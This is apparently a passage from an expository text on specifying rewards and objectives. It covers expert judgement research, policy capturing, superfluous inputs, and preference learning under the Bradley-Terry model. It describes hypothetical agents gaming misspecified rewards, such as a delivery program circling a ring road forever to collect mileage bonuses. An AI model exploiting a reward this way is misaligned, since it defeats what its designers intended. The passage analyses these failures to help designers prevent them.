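For example, a function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 gives 1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. If we ignore the small step penalty and score a parked car at 0, *p* is 10/11, so the function accepts one crash for every ten successful trips. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

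The comparison with drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine functions was written for a racing game. Knox and colleagues say a designer can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This is their answer to the possible objection that a realistic penalty would teach an unskilled agent never to move. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove well enough, and none worked from a stated level of acceptable risk.

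### Lay people with goals and rewards

The driving papers and the Booth study describe practice up to about 2023. Rani and colleagues have since tested people with far less training, and the results look better at first sight. The researchers define errors relative to one target behaviour. A specification is underspecified if some other behaviour would satisfy it equally well. It is overspecified if it singles out the target but a smaller specification would too. Size is the number of facts in a goal or the number of non-zero entries in a table of rewards. An overspecified answer is still correct by this definition, so overspecifying is a milder fault than including an irrelevant input that changes the choice.

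Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then had to specify that behaviour twice, once as a goal and once as a set of rewards.

| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
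| Suitcase task only, rewards for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake in the main study was to list a temporary fact, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", as if it had to be true at the end. People were describing how the robot did the job instead of the result, much as the driving researchers rewarded staying in lane. Rewards allow more of this because a designer can give points for an intermediate stage. Overspecified rewards (36% of answers in the main study) were also more common than underspecified ones (9%). In a separate test, 15 other people picked which of three videos matched a specification and were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Most participants still preferred goals, and writing rewards took them nearly twice as long.

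These results don't contradict Booth and colleagues. The agents in these tasks could not get stuck in loops, so participants could not make the mistake that sends a van back and forth forever. Each task also had only six or seven facts, all shown on the screen. Even so, about a third of the answers in the best reward condition were wrong. The study supports the claim that lay people handle rewards about as well as goals, but it doesn't show that they handle either well.

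### When simplicity is deliberate

A short specification can also be a sensible choice. Knox recommends starting with the simplest set of outcomes that separates more successful behaviour from less successful, and choosing rewards whose total means something. If an agent gets −1 per step until it finishes, the total measures the time taken. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the average total is the probability of winning. A dispatcher who knows nothing about machine learning can read "the program will minimise average delivery time" and object that it ignores tolls, but would struggle to find the same fault in a table of a dozen bonuses and penalties. Knox offers this as a sketch and says the field has no established best practices yet.

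A specification can be easy to read and still define the wrong outcome to predict. The child welfare tool predicted two plainly stated events, but neither was what the workers most needed to know.

Outcomes alone may also give a program too little to learn from. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, cites evidence that feedback on each reasoning step yields more reliable reward models than feedback on final answers alone. It also cites evidence that good models of this kind are hard to build, because poor annotation can distort the conclusions. Step-by-step judgements can therefore be useful as a training aid. Both Knox and Booth and colleagues advise designers to keep such aids in a separate function, so that they don't alter the statement of the task. In the hungry-and-thirsty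 study, 97% of participants added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain aim.

More recent methods are meant to spare people from having to judge each step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that, for certain objectives defined on the total reward, a program can derive the reward for each step automatically if the state includes a running record of past rewards, though a person still has to choose the objective. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward function's ordering of behaviour matches a person's.

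*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) presents a guided series of steps for turning a task description into a reward function. The steps are meant to prevent redundant terms, reward hacking and mismatches with people's preferences, and they base the reward on objectives that people state instead of on intermediate behaviour. The result is still a weighted sum, the form Knox recommends trying first. A weighted sum can include a deadline if lateness is treated as a separate outcome, with a value of 1 if the trip takes more than 35 minutes and 0 otherwise, and a weight of 20. But the dispatcher has to mention the deadline before anyone can add that term.

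## When do experts think their judgement is more complex than it is?

A dispatcher who sees a weighted sum of minutes, tolls and hard brakings may object that whether a toll is worth paying depends on everything else. Sometimes the objection is right, as with the 35-minute deadline. But experts can also describe thresholds and interactions that play little or no part in their judgements. In the courier example, adding 20 points for tolls above $5 made the program choose a worse route.

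To test whether an expert's judgement is as complex as they think, researchers compare the expert's account of it with a statistical model of their actual judgements. Psychologists have done this with clinicians, radiologists and stockbrokers.

### How policy capturing works

The method is called policy capturing, and it infers the weights an expert uses from many of their judgements:

1. The researcher describes many cases with the same list of inputs, and the expert rates each one.
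2. The expert rates the same cases again some days later, which shows how consistent the ratings are.
3. The researcher fits an additive model, rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, choosing the weights that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones.
4. The researcher fits another model that also has interactions, such as b₁₂x₁x₂, and checks whether it predicts better. The check should use new cases, because extra terms never worsen the fit to the old ones.

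An interaction is easiest to see with two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose roadworks and school traffic each add 4 minutes to a 30-minute trip with no tolls or hard braking. The true cost is 30 with neither delay, 34 with one, and 58 with both, because the trip then misses the deadline. If the delays added up, the trip with both would cost 38, so the interaction is 20. By contrast, suppose a $5 toll and one instance of hard braking each add 10 points to a 20-minute trip. The cost is 20 with neither, 30 with one, and 40 with both, so the interaction is zero. The toll adds 10 points to these ratings with or without hard braking, though a dispatcher might sincerely say that a toll is much worse on a rough trip.

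### What experts claimed and what the models showed

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In interviews, D said that scores mattered mainly when they were extreme, and that the scores for change and affiliation counted only as a pair, when both were quite high or both quite low. Hoffman presents a model along these lines, with two products of paired scores and a transformation that gives middling scores less influence. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores reached 0.91. D also divided 100 points among the inputs to show their importance, and gave both pairs more points than their weight in the ratings justified.

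Hoffman warns against generalising from one person, and a different translation of D's words into formulas might have fitted better. Some people also seem to use patterns. Two participants estimated intelligence from nine items of information. A weighted sum fitted one participant's ratings as well as their consistency allowed, but left about 18% of the consistent variation in the other's ratings unexplained.

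Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used a much larger set of judgements, collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists (13 staff and 16 trainees) saw the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. They rated each patient from least to most psychotic, knowing that all had been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl chose this task because clinical lore held that the pattern of scores was what mattered, so adding up single scales should work badly. Goldberg writes that the clinicians believed this too, but reports no measurement of their beliefs. An additive model's predictions still correlated about 0.77 with the typical clinician's ratings.

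Goldberg also compared each clinician with the additive model of that clinician, using the patients' actual diagnoses as the standard. The model was more accurate for 86% of the clinicians. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the models did better than their clinicians.

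A formula in the paper helps to explain why:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ (0.77) measures how well an additive model predicts the clinician's ratings, and Rₑ (0.46) measures how well another predicts the diagnosis. G (0.68) is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and C (0.08) is the correlation between their errors. With these average values, the additive part of the clinician's ratings contributes about 0.24 to accuracy, and the rest, including any valid use of patterns, contributes about 0.05. The model of the clinician is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ, or 0.31. Replacing the clinician with the model therefore improves accuracy slightly, because it gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 from patterns.

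Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) asked radiologists to judge from X-ray signs whether a stomach ulcer was malignant. Slovic (1968) reports in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* that the radiologists often interpreted one sign differently depending on another, but this had only a slight influence overall, and a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Slovic adds that experts generally claim to use information in patterns.

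Many analysts claim that nobody can interpret a recent price change without knowing the volume of sales. Slovic looked for such interactions between factors in how two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience, rated companies. One broker chose 11 factors, and Slovic gave each factor two levels, such as high or low yield. Every combination would have made 2,048 companies, so he used a sample of 128, assuming that interactions among larger groups of factors were negligible. Taken separately, the factors explained 72% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 80% in the other's, while interactions added only 7% and 5%.

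These percentages understate the interactions in one respect, because variance depends on the squares of the effects. An interaction a third as large as a main effect counts for only a ninth as much. When Slovic added up the sizes of the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. The claim about price and volume also held up, as both brokers read volume in light of the price trend, and in almost the same way. One explained that a falling price on high volume is a bad sign because everyone is selling, but the same fall on low volume shows that people are confident enough to hold on.

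Later work on Meehl's clinicians supports the same conclusion. According to *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, earlier attempts to find patterns in their ratings had failed for lack of good nonlinear models. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, added a term for the scatter of a patient's scores, which is large when some scores are much higher than others. The term was statistically significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians, including all 13 staff psychologists, and its average weight was larger for staff than for trainees. The clinicians were giving extra weight to the most alarming scores. But the term added only about 0.01 to the share of variance explained, which averaged roughly 0.58 without it.

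The rules that clinicians state seem less useful than the ones they follow. *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) cites Goldberg's test of 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI. Only one correlated significantly with the part of the diagnosis that an additive model missed, which is no more than chance would produce. Ganzach then tried two scatter rules inferred from the clinicians' ratings. On new patients, they raised the correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in one test and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Experts therefore seem right that they use patterns, but they overestimate how much the patterns matter and may describe the wrong ones.

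### What overstated complexity costs

None of these studies trained a program to act on the experts' judgements, but the extra complexity would require many more coefficients. With ten yes-or-no inputs, an additive model has 11 coefficients, one for each input plus a constant. Allowing every pair of inputs to interact adds 45 more, and allowing every possible interaction brings the total to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is as many coefficients as there are distinct cases, so the model becomes a list of separate verdicts and can't predict a case that the expert hasn't judged.

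Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they predict new cases better than equal weights. The table applies this rule to ten inputs, treating each interaction as a predictor. The last column uses the pace of Slovic's first broker, who took ten and a half hours to rate 128 companies.

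| Model | Coefficients | Cases needed | Hours of the expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 150–200 | 12–16 |
| With all pairs | 56 | 825–1,100 | 68–90 |
| With every interaction | 1,024 | about 15,000–20,000 | about 1,260–1,680 |

A specific claim is much easier to check than "it depends on everything", which gives the designer no particular coefficient to add. If the dispatcher says that tolls matter more on rough trips, the designer can add one coefficient and see whether it helps.

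The designer may instead give up on an explicit specification. Dawes describes a university committee that had to cut fellowships in 1970. He proposed a points system based on explicit measures of merit and need, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that cutting fellowships by intuition was politically and ethically impossible.

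Without an explicit rule, a designer might train the program on the expert's overall verdicts, which can contain less information than the expert's separate observations. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did.

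### Why a good fit does not prove that the judgement is simple

Hoffman called his models "paramorphic", a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is a correct but incomplete description of each. Similarly, a model can reproduce an expert's judgements without revealing how the expert reaches them. Hoffman points out that X + Y equals the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY whenever the sum is positive, so no set of judgements could show which of the two an expert was computing.

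This matters little to a designer if the formulas always agree, because a specification has to reproduce the expert's evaluation, not their reasoning. The danger is that a model agrees with the expert on ordinary cases but not on unusual ones. Dawes reports an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, shape and greyness. Every term in this formula is an interaction, yet an equally weighted sum of the three inputs correlated 0.97 with it.

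A program that ranks ellipses by the sum of their values would choose a lopsided one with values 1, 1 and 5 over one with 2, 2 and 2, because the sums are 7 and 6. But their true values are 11 and 12. The error is much worse with more extreme options. The values 0, 0 and 10 have a larger sum than 3, 3 and 3, but their true value is 0 instead of 27. A program that searches widely for high sums is likely to find options like these.

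A good fit is also weak evidence about the weights. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 models for each of five studies, choosing every weight at random except for its sign. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

| What people judged | Who judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
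| Students' grades | 80 Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades | 41 Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | Participants in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges did better than the judges every time, but models with equal weights did better still. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing inputs and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the evaluation, but bad at combining them. Additive models work well when more of an input always pushes the evaluation the same way, whatever the other inputs are. This condition did not hold for Slovic's first broker, who preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising, so no single weight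 for yield could be right.

Sometimes a designer can remove an apparent complexity by measuring an input differently. Dawes knew of only one published study in which experts predicted better than additive models of them. In that study, by Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very skewed distributions, and 72% of the new models did better than their officers. Treating lateness as a separate outcome likewise removes the apparent complexity of the dispatcher's deadline.

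### Rare cases that override the rule

Meehl raised a different objection in the 1950s. If a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a designer to estimate from a sample how much weight to give them, and a broken leg overrides the other inputs instead of adding to them.

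Measures of overall fit barely change when a model ignores rare cases. Suppose the penalty scores for ordinary trips have a variance of 100, and a closed bridge adds 50 points to one trip in 1,000. The closures add only about 2.5 to the variance, so a model that ignores them can still explain about 98% of it.

But people can use this argument to dismiss any formula. Dawes recounts that a veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who did better. He thinks people remember the times when somebody's intuition beat a formula, and suggests that clinicians keep records of their own predictions. An expert who says that exceptions are common should be able to give examples.

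### Testing the models where they disagree

A better test than overall fit is to compare the decisions that the two models lead to. When both models choose the same route, it makes no difference which one the designer uses. It follows that:

average extra regret from the additive model = chance that the models disagree × average extra regret when they disagree

The designer can run both models on many choices and ask the expert to judge only the disagreements, without saying which model picked which route. Some disagreements should appear twice to check that the expert is consistent. Suppose the models disagree on 30 choices out of 1,000, and the additive model's routes are 12 points worse on average in those 30. The extra regret averages 0.36 points over all 1,000 choices, which may not justify collecting thousands more judgements. If one of the 30 routes leads to a closed bridge, the designer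 can add a rule for closed bridges and leave the rest of the model additive.

The choices need to include unusual routes that a capable planner might find, because a sample of past trips may contain few cases where the models differ. The test also covers only the inputs that somebody has named. If nobody has mentioned bridge closures, both models will send the van to the bridge, so there will be no disagreement to show the expert.

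## Which inputs do experts name that do not matter?

A dispatcher can also name inputs that make no difference. One who lists "minutes, tolls, hard braking and turns" has named one too many, because turns are not part of the true cost. An input can be superfluous in three ways:

- An irrelevant input has no bearing on the outcome at all, such as the colour of the van.
- A redundant input does affect the outcome, but only through another input that the specification already counts. Turns slow a van down, and the minutes include that delay.
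- A means mistaken for an end is something people want only because it usually leads to what they really want. A dispatcher may like drivers to use the ring road because it is normally quick.

The kinds overlap. Miles on the ring road, for example, are a means, but they are also redundant once the specification includes minutes. A redundant input mainly distorts the weights, whereas a program can increase a means without achieving the end it is supposed to serve.

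In the courier example, a penalty of 3 points per turn made the program choose route B over A, for a regret of 16. At *v* points per turn, A's total is 42 + 12*v* and B's is 58 + 4*v*, so B's total is lower only when *v* is more than 2. Some superfluous inputs can't affect the choice at any weight. For example, a 5-point penalty for rain adds 5 to every route's total, so the order of the routes doesn't change.

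### Plausible reasons and long lists

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a judgement using a theory of what would plausibly cause it, so they may name factors that had no influence and miss others that did.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe a well-known experiment in which people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings, and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. The participants said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

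Newell and Shanks think the experiment shows much less than this. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time from left to right. If they prefer each item that seems no worse than the last, they end up choosing one on the right, but they are still choosing by quality. Similarly, someone who rents the apartment she saw on Thursday is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that hint at the expected answer. Later studies found that people predict their own responses better than observers do, which Nisbett and Wilson had doubted.

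The claim that people know no more about their own judgements than an onlooker does therefore looks too strong. It would still matter to a designer if experts sometimes named an input because it sounds like a good reason, even though they don't use it. For example, a dispatcher knows that turning across traffic is slow, so they may say "avoid turns" even if they have never rejected a route because of its turns.

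Asking experts for a list probably adds to the problem, because including a plausible item takes no effort. Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, argue that people are excellent at listing issues relevant to almost any decision, even an unfamiliar one, but inept at picking out the ones that matter to a particular decision maker. In their example, a car buyer who cares about fuel and never does repairs should look at mileage ratings and ignore whether the engine has metric or English measurements. They think decisions are hard more often because people consider too much than because they consider too little.

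Holtzman and Breese report no experiment. Their view can be consistent with the finding of Bond and colleagues that students listed fewer than half of their own objectives, because a long list can still have gaps. For example, someone could easily make a dozen general remarks about cars and forget that they need room for a pushchair.

Lay people also suggest inputs that seem redundant or irrelevant. In *Democratizing AI* (Bagrow, 2020), 50 online crowd workers each proposed something to predict about a person and exactly four questions whose answers should help. One wanted to predict annual income from hourly pay, hours per week, weeks per year and whether the person had a job. The last question is redundant because the hours already reveal the answer. Another, predicting whether someone has a good doctor, asked how much the person weighs.

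Other workers generally rated the proposed inputs as useful. But when Bagrow collected data and trained models on the ten tasks that workers had ranked as most important, many of the models did little better than models trained on shuffled data. This doesn't prove that the inputs were useless, because the poor results may be partly due to nearly everyone giving the same answer to some target questions. The workers also had to fill four slots, even if they doubted that the fourth input was useful. The study had no group of domain experts, who might well have chosen better inputs.

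### Stated weights and fitted weights

Policy capturing checks experts directly by comparing the weights they state with the weights fitted to their judgements. According to Newell and Shanks, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such work found "serious discrepancies" between the two. Judges tended to overstate their reliance on minor inputs and understate their reliance on major ones.

A study of 13 professional stockbrokers the following year found a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and fitted weights. Each of the eight inputs was the most important according to at least one broker. Judges in this kind of research also tend to say they used more inputs than their judgements reflect. A designer who copied the stated weights would give minor inputs too much influence, and might add terms for inputs the expert hardly used.

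Evans and colleagues built tasks in which novices learned to predict whether fictional candidates would suit a job from the results of several ability tests, some of which were irrelevant by design. After 80 to 100 rounds with feedback and 40 without, the novices rated each test's relevance from 1 to 7. They gave reliably different ratings to relevant and irrelevant tests in only one of three prediction tasks. Newell and Shanks object that the novices did three such tasks in a session, with the tests labelled A to F each time, and may have mixed them up.

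Studies of experts raise similar doubts. A judge gives the stated weights once, at the end, while the fitted weights draw on every judgement. The question "How important is this?" is also ambiguous, because it may mean important in the world or important in the judge's own ratings. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch between the two sets of weights may come from a poor statistical model, a poor way of questioning the judge, or both, so it does not necessarily mean that the judge lacks insight.

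One of these doubts concerns redundant inputs. Harries and colleagues describe a doctor who uses either excess weight or blood pressure when deciding about hypertension, because the two usually go together in real patients. Researchers often construct cases where the two are unrelated, to separate their effects. The doctor may still switch between them in these cases, then rate both as highly important, while a model fitted to the doctor's decisions gives each only a moderate weight. The doctor's account may be honest and fairly accurate, but a designer who gives both inputs their full stated weight will count them twice.

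The main evidence that judges do know their own policies comes from recognition tests. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty showed undergraduates an array of weight profiles and asked them to find their own. They reported an "astonishing degree of insight", although the students' stated weights matched their fitted weights no better than in earlier studies. Harries and colleagues repeated the test with general practitioners, ten months after the doctors had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

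These results are strong evidence that judges have some insight. They are less reassuring for someone who has asked an open question, because judges can recognise a profile much more easily than they can produce one. For almost every participant in Reilly and Doherty's experiments, the fitted weights predicted new judgements better than the stated weights did. A structured interview may narrow the gap. Ikomi and Guion interviewed 19 flight instructors this way, and for 12 of them, the policy the instructor described predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did.

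In a more recent test, lay people reported their own weights much more accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had online participants in the United States make 100 choices between two homes or two films, described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists and others in the field had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy inferred the weights less accurately than the participant reported them.

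About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and most could say which one. People can therefore know that they ignored eight of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues also allowed for such shortcuts when fitting their models. Earlier studies did not, so some of the discrepancies they found may be due to poor models.

But the participants were well placed to report how they chose. They had been told to notice how they were choosing, they reported straight afterwards, and they had a list of nine attributes to rate. A dispatcher answering an open question has to come up with the list and summarise years of work. The participants were also describing their own tastes, which have no separate standard of correctness.

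### When irrelevant material sways the judgement itself

An expert may name an irrelevant input because it does influence their judgement. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, found that irrelevant information affected the judgements of 12 soil judges, who were experienced students rather than professionals. A lecture on the problem barely helped. Interactive training with practice reduced the influence of the irrelevant information and made the judgements more accurate. The benefit seemed to last when the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later. All the judges had the lecture before the practice, so the improvement may have come from the two combined.

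*The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* summarises earlier experiments on auditors, which found that irrelevant information also weakens the effect of relevant information. So the harm may extend to the inputs that belong in the specification.

Fitted weights don't solve this problem, because they reproduce whatever influenced the judge. If a dispatcher marks down routes through a district they dislike, a model fitted to their ratings will too. The soil judges' lecture also suggests that an expert could learn that an input is irrelevant, leave it out of their stated policy, and still be influenced by it. The stated policy would then be a better specification than the judgements. Whether the stated or the fitted weights are closer to the true evaluation depends on where the error entered, and comparing them can't show that without an outside standard, such as a laboratory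 test of the soil.

### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose each turn takes half a minute. If each minute lowers the score by 1 point, a turn already lowers it by 0.5 points. Adding a separate penalty of 3 points per turn brings the total to 3.5, seven times the true effect. In general, if one unit of a redundant input adds *a* units to another input with weight *w*, its true effect is *aw*, and a separate penalty of *v* raises this to *aw* + *v*.

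Even a small penalty can change a decision. If the designer adds 0.5 points per turn, each turn counts double. A detour that avoids four turns but makes the trip a minute longer overall raises the true cost by 1. The stated cost changes by 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so the program takes the detour.

Double counting also distorts trade-offs with unrelated inputs. If fuel use rises in proportion to travel time, and the dispatcher's point per minute already covers it, a fuel penalty worth another point per minute doubles the weight on time. The program will then pay tolls to save minutes that aren't worth the money, as it did when a designer raised that weight to make up for a missing deadline.

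Two terms that measure the same thing do no harm if their weights add up to the right total, which here means half a point per minute for each. But this is true only while the two inputs rise and fall together. If the firm buys electric vans, the fuel term drops to zero and time has only half the weight it should.

### Rewarding the means

Rewarding a means to an end can do much more damage. Suppose the dispatcher likes the ring road, so the designer gives the program 2 points for each mile driven on it. At 60 miles an hour, each mile takes a minute and loses 1 point, so every extra mile gains a net point. With no time limit, the program scores highest by circling the city forever, like the van that looped for progress points. The 20-point late penalty doesn't prevent this, because another 20 miles make up for it.

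At half a point per mile, each extra circuit loses points and the circling stops, although the program still favours the ring road more than it should. The bonus for a repeatable means therefore has to be smaller than the points lost in earning it again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* showed that a large reward for the end does not prevent the problem by itself. The lane-keeping bonuses in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed also reward a means.

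A short calculation shows why a superfluous bonus is more dangerous than a superfluous penalty. Let *f* be the true cost, *x* the amount of the superfluous input and *v* the penalty on each unit, so the stated cost is *f* + *vx*. If the program chooses route *c* and the best route is *b*, then

*f*(*c*) + *vx*(*c*) ≤ *f*(*b*) + *vx*(*b*), so regret = *f*(*c*) − *f*(*b*) ≤ *v*[*x*(*b*) − *x*(*c*)].

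For routes A and B, the limit is 3 × (12 − 4) = 24, and the actual regret was 16. No route can have fewer than zero turns, so a penalty of 3 can't cause a regret above 36 while A remains the best route, however many new routes the program discovers. With a bonus, the limit becomes *v*[*x*(*c*) − *x*(*b*)], which grows with every mile the van drives around the ring road.

### Inputs that matter only in rare cases

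An input can matter even if it has made no difference so far. A dispatcher might mention the height of bridges, although every bridge on the firm's usual routes is far taller than its vans. A model fitted to past trips would give bridge height no weight. But a lower bridge could change the evaluation of a route, so bridge height belongs in the specification.

Past cases can easily include none where such an input matters. If a low bridge affects one trip in 1,000, the chance that 300 trips include no affected trip is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The firm would need roughly 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of including at least one.

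The dispatcher may be able to show that an input matters by describing a trip on which that input alone would change their verdict. This is easy for bridge height. For turns, they might think of a van full of wedding cakes, in which case the designer should penalise turns only when the load is fragile. If they can't think of a case but still feel that the input matters, a small penalty is a fairly safe precaution, because the regret it can cause is limited. It is better to leave out a bonus for something that may be only a means to an end.

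## Does asking for comparisons avoid these failures?

A dispatcher who can't say how much hard braking matters may still know which of two trips was better. Preference comparisons use that knowledge directly. Developers often train language models on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The dispatcher no longer has to recall every input or put a number on it, but someone still has to decide what the program measures, which trips the dispatcher sees, and how to interpret the choices. Each of the four errors has a counterpart in those decisions.

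### How a program learns a reward from choices

Most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(C) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the model gives the probability that a person picks A as

P(A over C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(C))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(C)))].

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In the courier example, if the reward is the cost divided by 10 with the sign reversed, route A scores −4.2 and route C scores −5.8, so the dispatcher picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6)), or about 0.83. The choice of divisor determines how consistently the dispatcher picks the route with the higher reward. Without dividing by 10, the gap would be 16 points and the dispatcher would almost never pick C.

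To learn the weights, the program adjusts them until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose it knows every weight except *w*, the penalty for each hard braking. Route C's total is then 28 + 3*w*, and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(3*w* − 14)/10)). This is 0.20 if *w* is 0 and 0.83 if *w* is 10. If the dispatcher picks A in about 83 out of 100 such comparisons, the best estimate of *w* is about 10. If the dispatcher picks A every time, a larger *w* always fits better, so this pair shows that braking matters but not how much.

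Comparing A and B gives no information about the weight on braking, because neither route has any braking. The probability is the same whether *w* is 0 or 1,000. A program can't learn the weight of an input that never differs within a pair. Sometimes this does no harm, as with rain, which adds the same penalty to every route. But if the firm's records contain only gentle drivers, even thousands of comparisons won't determine the weight on braking, and a better planner may later find routes where that weight matters.

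### Inputs missing from the data or hidden from the judge

In a comparison, people can react to an input they would not have thought to mention. This is an advantage over open questions, since the students who listed their objectives recognised more than twice as many as they recalled. However, the program can only give weight to inputs in its data.

Suppose the dispatcher prefers A to C because of the braking, but the data include only minutes, tolls and turns. Route A takes two minutes longer than C, costs $6 more and has four more turns. The program can fit this choice only by counting at least one of these as an advantage. Other comparisons will move the weights back towards sensible values, but the missing input will still distort them.

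*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested this with a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient. The preferences came from a known reward function, not from people. When the data contained every relevant input, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and some weight on joint movements that did not affect the true reward.

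A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even without information about the food, but a program could not learn from comparisons what the task was.

The opposite problem occurs when the program has an input that the judge can't see. If the dispatcher compares routes on a map that shows only minutes and tolls, A appears to cost 42 and C appears to cost 28. By the same formula, the dispatcher will pick C about 80% of the time. Even if the firm has perfect records of hard braking, a program fitted to these choices will give braking a weight of zero. More comparisons would only make that estimate look more certain.

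### A wrong assumption about how people compare

Under the usual version of the Bradley-Terry model, people add up the rewards in each trajectory and tend to prefer the larger sum. This assumption can be too simple, especially when people compare short segments of a longer task.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Suppose the goal is five moves away, and a judge compares two clips of three moves each. In the coin clip, the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects a coin, for a sum of −2. In the direct clip, it drives towards the goal, for a sum of −3. If people compare sums, they should pick the coin clip 73% of the time. Yet many would surely prefer the direct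 clip, because it leaves the vehicle only two moves from the goal.

Another option is to assume that people compare regret, meaning here how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. At the start, the best attainable total is 50 − 5 = 45. After the direct clip, the vehicle can still reach a total of −3 + 48 = 45, so the regret is 0. After the coin clip, the vehicle is eight moves from the goal and can reach only −2 + 42 = 40, so the regret is 5. A judge who compares regret picks the direct clip more than 99% of the time.

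If a program is designed to treat this judge's choice as a comparison of sums, it will interpret the choice incorrectly. It may infer that coins are bad, or that every move towards the goal deserves points. Giving points for every such move would resemble the progress bonus that kept the delivery van driving back and forth.

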